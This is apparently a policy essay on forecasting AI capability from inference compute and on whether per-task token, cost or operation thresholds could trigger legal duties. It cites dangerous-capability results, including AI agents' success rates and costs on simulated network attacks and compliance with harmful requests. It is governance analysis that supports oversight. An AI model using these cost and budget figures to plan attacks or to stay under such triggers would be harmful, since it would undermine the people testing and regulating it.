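A common way to forecast success over many repeated attempts is to measure pass@k for small values of k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method often predicts poorly and can even give success rates above 100%. One reason is that success in the first few attempts depends mostly on how many tasks are easy, while success after 1,000 attempts depends on the hardest ones.

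Their alternative estimates how difficulty varies across tasks:

1. Make some attempts at each task, with more attempts at the tasks that seem hardest.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the tasks' chances of success.
3. Use the fitted curve to calculate the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k for the larger k.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on programming and mathematics problems, and on attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Each problem had 10,000 recorded attempts, so they could compare the forecasts with real results. Their method gave the most accurate forecasts across the models and datasets they tested.

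Its accuracy still depends on whether the beta distribution describes the tasks well. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that without such an assumption, results from a fixed number of attempts per task cannot, in general, determine the result for a larger number. Testing more tasks does not solve the problem.

For example, suppose one task has a success chance of 0.001 per attempt and another is impossible. In 16 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of producing no successes, so the two tasks will usually look identical. In 1,000 attempts, the first has a 63% chance of at least one success, while the second will still have none.

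Singh and Singh used the same kind of data as Kazdan and colleagues to calculate which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with results from 16 attempts. The highest of these rates was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts per task, the uncertainty on the mathematics problems fell to about 3%, but this calculation assumes an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

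On one set of school-level mathematics problems, the beta method underestimated the failure rate by a factor of at least 85. The error was small in percentage points because the true rate was only about 0.2% and came from a single hard problem. A similar error could matter much more if that problem were a dangerous task.

Tasks that a model has never solved are especially hard to forecast. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 competitive programming problems. For each of those 87 problems, the chance of success on a single attempt could still be as high as about 0.0003, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

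Small trials seem more useful for deciding how to divide a budget than for predicting the final score. Iyengar's method uses a trial of typically 8 to 64 attempts per task to choose which models to run, how many attempts to make and how strictly to check the answers. Across several allocation problems, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best option on new tasks. An error that affects every option equally does not change which is best, so the choice can be good even when the predicted score is wrong. The method predicted scores better than power-law fitting when an imperfect checker limited success, but not when predicting pass@k with a perfect checker.

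### Forecasting longer runs

Those forecasts cover repeated attempts with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, as an agent does during a long run. Serial scaling is harder to forecast, because a model may behave differently once a run is longer than those in its training.

Many current models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which used a limited amount of computation on each practice task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between a model that improves with more computation only up to that amount and one that keeps improving beyond it. Tillman calls the second case "compute extrapolation".

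A few unusually long training tasks could make the limit look much higher than it effectively was. Tillman therefore uses an amount N, chosen so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each. He then describes a model's extrapolation with two numbers:

- The **ceiling** is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. If a model improves up to 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20.
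- The **slope** compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the curve below N would predict. If a model scores 40% at N, and the earlier curve points to 60% at 100 times N, an actual score of 50% gives a slope of 0.5.

Tillman says that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving near their training limit, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation beyond it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise partial progress. He also argues that extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities.

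AISI's results fit this account, since its newer models kept improving at budgets where some older ones had levelled off. They do not confirm it, because developers may have trained the newer models on longer tasks. Tillman acknowledges that people outside the laboratories cannot identify N because they do not know how much computation the training tasks used. A tester who sees a curve rising at 50 million tokens therefore cannot tell whether the model is still within its training range. If it is, the curve could soon flatten.

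Forecasts for future models add another source of error. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's time horizons. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Budget curves are also hard to extrapolate. Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful token budget grew over time, so the budget at which one model stops improving is a poor guide to where its successor will stop.

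## Can these curves justify a per-task compute trigger?

The published curves do not identify a per-task token count at which legal duties should begin. Full attacks on simulated networks have needed large budgets, but some models have solved long hacking tasks with small ones, and ordinary software work can use as many tokens as an attack. The curves better support a rule that bases duties on what a model can do when testers give it a large budget.

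### Proposals to count inference

Most writers who want the law to take account of inference would change the rules for models. Ord, for example, suggested keeping a threshold of 10^26 operations and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use large inference budgets. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, would fall between the two. Caparelli Piochi writes in *The Inference Gap* that its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, yet it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. Ord cautioned that a second threshold would complicate the rules and make the boundary less clear.

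In his first paper, early in 2025, Ord described inference scaling as breaking the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that it complicates the strategy. His reasons were that models with a lot of training also benefit from inference, and that inference techniques eventually plateau. Ruiloba Portilla later found that models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens, which supports Ord's later view.

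*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* comes closest to a per-task rule, because Pistillo and Villalobos count the computation behind a single request. The amount they treat as normal grows with the square root of a model's training computation, and is about 10^11 for a model trained with 10^24 operations. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount improves performance about as much as 100 times more training computation. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that gains continue at higher amounts, with 100,000 to 1 million times the normal amount matching 1,000 to 10,000 times more training computation.

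In their example, a developer raises this model's inference from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request. They treat the excess as equivalent to 100 times more training, which brings the total to 10^26 and puts the model over the European threshold. They state the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

The baseline is a more serious problem. At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 operations has about 91 billion parameters and performs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. The "normal" baseline is therefore less than the compute needed for one token, and 10^15 operations produce a reply of about 5,500 tokens, a length reasoning models often reach. An agent run of 50 million tokens would exceed the baseline by nearly eight orders of magnitude, well outside the range for which Pistillo and Villalobos give a conversion.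 In any case, the calculation determines whether the duties apply to a model, not to a task.

Lennart Heim's work also concerns models, and he and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable metric for finding those that deserve oversight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote, suggests that regulators could also consider the compute used for a single inference to gauge capability more accurately. The article adds that this may be impractical because developers rarely publish the data, new techniques keep changing the amount of computation needed, and researchers know less about how inference compute relates to capability. AISI's curves have since provided some evidence on that relationship for hacking.

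Later proposals mostly concern testing and monitoring. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set for a single model call, and run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget they offer. A per-call limit is a poor guide to the budget for a whole task, because an agent may make hundreds of calls.

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference, including metering each request and capping a customer's rate of use, but none imposes a duty once a task uses a set amount of compute. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the improvement from extra inference "inference gain". They recommend supplementing the existing rules for models with rules for AI systems, companies, agents and cloud services.

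None of these works specifies how much computation per task would trigger duties. The case for a per-task trigger has to come from the arguments for training thresholds and from the test results.

### The case for a cheap first filter

A compute threshold can be imprecise if it only determines which models get tested. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators restrict only the models whose results justify it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays only for testing, and small companies below it avoid that expense. The essay suggests that the threshold could also account for inference.

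A per-task filter could work the same way. A task that passed the line would only get a closer look, perhaps by an automated check. The hacking results support this idea. In AISI's tests up to mid-2026, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. Later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the hardened Zero Energy network cost $168, many times the cost of an ordinary chatbot reply.

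Such a filter could be useful even if nearly every task it flagged was harmless. Suppose one in 100,000 long agent tasks is an attack, and the line flags 90% of attacks and 5% of ordinary tasks. Out of 10 million tasks, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and about 500,000 ordinary tasks. Only about one in 5,600 flagged tasks would be an attack, but 95% fewer tasks would need to be examined.

These rates are invented, and the benefit depends on attacks exceeding the threshold far more often than ordinary tasks do. Missing an attack is also worse than flagging an ordinary task, because a reviewer can clear the flagged task, but nobody examines an attack that stays below the threshold.

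The comparison with training thresholds is limited because a per-task trigger set at 30 million tokens would put the burden of testing on individual programmers too. Training a model above the training thresholds costs millions of dollars, so the companies that do it can afford the testing. Using 30 million tokens on a task costs about $26 at the price of AISI's Opus runs.

A training threshold also selects models for testing, and one round of tests on a model informs decisions about all its later uses. If every task above a compute threshold triggered a test of the model, testers would repeat the same test and get the same result. A per-task trigger would instead have to prompt a review of the task itself, and a model's capability curve doesn't show whether a particular task is an attack.

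### A steady slope has no obvious place for a line

Only hacking clearly meets the condition that performance on hazardous tasks rises with inference budget. The evidence for biology comes mostly from harmless tasks, and the results for AI research are mixed.

Even for hacking, the log-linear gains in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* do not supply a number. A legislator could instead choose a level of success that seems dangerous and read off the budget. If success is S₀ at a budget of B₀ and rises by b points per doubling, it reaches the level L at

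B = B₀ × 2^((L − S₀)/b).

AISI's illustrative model gains about 5.4 percentage points each time its token budget doubles, and it succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens. Experts who considered a 20% success rate dangerous would set the trigger at about 14 million tokens, while experts who chose 30% would set it at 50 million. This ten-point disagreement changes the trigger by a factor of 3.6. If the model gained only 2 points per doubling, the same disagreement would change the trigger by a factor of 32.

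Some curves visibly level off. That point helps testers decide when they can stop adding compute, but a trigger set there would come too late, because the model has already made nearly all its gains.

A per-task compute trigger could be justified even though the curves show no break. Technical measures of performance also improve smoothly with training compute, and lawmakers still set a threshold of 10^25 operations. The justification for that figure is that it was close to the training compute of the largest models of the time and picked out a small group of them. A per-task trigger could have a similar basis if harmful tasks made up an unusually large share of the tasks that use the most compute. The published tests give no sign of this, since their largest budgets, up to 1 billion tokens in MirrorCode's main experiment, went to rebuilding ordinary programs.

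*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the Terminal-Bench programming tests, found that the budget can affect which models look efficient. It describes any fixed budget as "an arbitrary operating point" and recommends that testers set a justified minimum and check how far the results depend on it.

### Lines at 2.5, 10 and 30 million tokens

Three token counts recur in AISI's results: the 2.5 million it uses as a standard limit when comparing models on hacking tasks, the 10 million from which it reported additional solved tasks, and the 30 million needed for full attacks on The Last Ones. The table shows what a trigger set at each count would have caught and missed.

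| Line (tokens per task) | Hacking that stayed within it | Hacking that needed more | Ordinary work that could pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks; GPT-5.5 solved five | Full attack on The Last Ones | TerminalBench runs, which published tests allow up to 7.3 million |
| 10 million | GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 10.5 hours | About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks; full attack on The Last Ones | SWE-Bench Pro runs, which published tests allow up to 16 million |
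| 30 million | Everything in the two rows above, and partial attacks on The Last Ones | Some of AISI's hacking tasks, which took up to 50 million; nearly all full attacks on The Last Ones | MirrorCode runs, with up to 1 billion |

The 2.5-million-token trigger would have missed attacks on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, and it would have wrongly flagged software work well within the usual limits. Some routine biology would also exceed it. At its top setting, Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of 3.7 million tokens to plan one harmless DNA assembly.

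A trigger set at 10 million tokens would still miss most of the hacking tasks that models have solved. The Decoder's figure implies that GPT-5.3 Codex, released in early 2026, could succeed about half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert more than a day, without exceeding that limit. The trigger would also catch some ordinary programming. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, allow between 473,000 and 16 million tokens per run, depending on the tester.

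A typical run may use less than the limit of 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues also recorded how many runs used their whole budget, and two of their limits happen to match the lines in the table. The lower figure in each range comes from runs in which the model learned whether its answers were right.

- On TerminalBench, 13% to 34% of runs reached the limit of 10 million tokens.
- On FrontierMath, 5% to 6% of runs reached the same limit.
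- On SWE-Bench Pro, 0.3% to 8% of runs reached the limit of 30 million.

These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, since the scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to try again. Even so, they suggest that a 10-million-token trigger would flag more than a few ordinary tasks. A 30-million-token trigger would work better, because it would exempt most SWE-Bench Pro runs and still catch nearly every full attack on The Last Ones that AISI reported up to mid-2026.

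That makes 30 million the best of the three, but the figure comes from a single simulated network. A trigger set there would also miss most successes on single hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI warned against treating any one benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

A per-task compute trigger would flag failed runs more often than successful ones, because failed runs can continue until the budget is gone. On Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average and all runs averaged $40.18, so a $20 trigger would probably have flagged mostly failures. High token use on a hacking task can therefore mean that the model is struggling.

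The threshold would also depend on the model and its scaffold. Newer models used fewer output tokens for each hacking task they solved. *Benchmarks as Software* found that much of the difference between two scaffolds disappeared when the slower one had more time. The same model could do the same work above or below the threshold, depending on how efficiently its scaffold used the budget.

Some of the most accessible hazards fall far below all three figures. RAND's agents solved all of the hacking tasks in one set for less than $20. In the laboratory trial with novices, the heaviest user needed only 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, so even a person whom AI helped substantially would not have exceeded the lowest figure. There is even less support for the condition that test performance tracks real harm, because AISI's ranges had no active defenders and an attacker may not be able to retry.

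### Lines for particular domains

A separate threshold for each domain would avoid comparing network attacks with routine programming. Executive Order 14110 set a precedent with its threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. This threshold was lower because specialised models may pose serious risks with far less training than general ones, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains. By the same reasoning, a legislator might choose 30 million tokens for network attacks and far fewer for virology.

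The evidence does not show where to set a per-task compute trigger. For biology, no published curve shows the budget at which a model's help becomes dangerous, and the curves for the harmless DNA tasks differed greatly between models. For hacking, a trigger low enough to catch what Mythos Preview did within 2.5 million tokens would also cover much of the work companies do to test their own security.

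Such a rule would filter tasks mostly by separating hacking from other work. Once someone has established that a task is an attack on a network, its token count adds little information about whether it is dangerous, since attacks that use few tokens can also succeed.

### Lines in money or operations

Money has the advantage of limiting attackers directly, whereas the same number of tokens costs very different amounts on different models. AISI considers Irregular's cost per success, which includes failed attempts, useful for estimating whether an attack is economically feasible. A legislator could compare this cost with what criminals can afford.

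This argument is a better case for a cost limit in model tests than for a trigger. An attack that costs $10 is more worrying than the same attack at $10,000, because more people can afford it. A trigger that begins above a certain cost would catch the expensive attack and miss the cheap one. With a cost limit, testers would check whether the model can carry out a given attack for less than that amount.

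A fixed dollar threshold would also go out of date quickly. A $300 threshold would have covered at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy (median cost $429) but missed at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The trend in prices is even steeper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, $100 of work would cost about $1.37 a year later.

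Operations would fit existing law better, since training thresholds already use them. They also take account of model size, which a token count ignores.

The other advantage of counting operations is that the count can include work done outside the model, such as the experiments that made up most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs. For the model's own work, Ansari's survey shows that the main providers already report cached and reasoning tokens separately, so operations can be estimated more closely than from the raw token count alone.

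However, a more accurate count of operations is not a better measure of danger. Caching alone can change the number of operations in the same agent run by a factor of 50. Better models may also need fewer operations for the same result. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. If parameter counts grow with the square root of training compute, the weaker models performed about 4.5 times as many operations, so they would reach a per-task compute trigger first.

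### A line set after a capability test

A trigger that follows a capability test has the best chance of meeting the five conditions. Testers would first measure a model's whole curve on hazardous tasks. If the model reached a dangerous level of success at any realistic budget, the regulator would set a per-task line for that model at the budget where it did so. An agreed level of danger would then justify the number. Less capable models would have no line, which would spare many ordinary users.

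By the time the regulator has tested a model enough to calculate the line, it already knows that the model is dangerous. The line then only exempts tasks that use less compute, which is safe only if the model can do little harm below it. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's longest tasks show that this can be false for the models that matter most. The exemption would be easier to defend for a dangerous model that still needs large budgets to do harm.

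The trigger threshold would also need frequent revision, since AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed between two checkpoints of the same model. It would still catch ordinary work, because knowing that a model can attack a network does not reveal which of its 30-million-token tasks are attacks.

### Duties that depend on measured capability

AI labs' safety frameworks classify models by what they can do. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings, for example, can cover a model that succeeds at a hazardous task with very few tokens, which a per-task compute trigger would miss.

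Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on such tests, provided they assume large inference budgets. He argues that the EU's AI Act allows this, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but that California's SB 53 does not. He notes that the European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute.

A capability test also needs a budget, so someone would still have to choose a number. Caparelli Piochi would use the largest budget the developer offers. Goemans and colleagues would base the budget on the attacker, asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. A test that simulates small criminal groups might then allow a few hundred dollars per attempt, and one that simulates governments far more.

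AISI recommends reporting the whole curve. It now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is working on "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped solving additional tasks. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers should document how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it receives, and should compare successive models over the same range of budgets.

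Mistakes in choosing a test budget matter less than mistakes in choosing a legal trigger. Too large a budget wastes money, but if the budget is too small, the curve will often still be rising at the limit, so testers can see that the model could do more. Regulators who set a trigger too high have no comparable sign, because attacks that use less compute than the trigger look like any other small task.

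The results on Zero Energy show how such a rule might work. Suppose duties applied to any model that could complete the range in most runs at a median cost below $500. Both Astra models would qualify, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed it, would not. Raising the threshold to $1,000 would not change these results, while lowering it to $250 would exclude GPT-6 Astra. The threshold still matters, but the rule would cover all uses of a qualifying model, including cheap ones.

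Capability tests have serious weaknesses of their own. Someone has to decide which tasks are dangerous, and at what success rate. Developers may also miss abilities that others later draw out with better scaffolds or more compute. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to anticipate all of these. They point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Ranking models at one budget can therefore be a poor guide to which ones need the most thorough testing.

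Transformer's main reason for keeping a compute threshold as a first filter is that testing every new model at large budgets would be expensive. Training compute can still serve as that filter, although a threshold of 10^25 operations would leave out a model like DeepSeek-R1, which Ord's lower threshold of 10^24 would include. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had developed models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had developed models above 10^24, so the lower threshold would have covered a larger but still manageable group. Both numbers have probably grown since.
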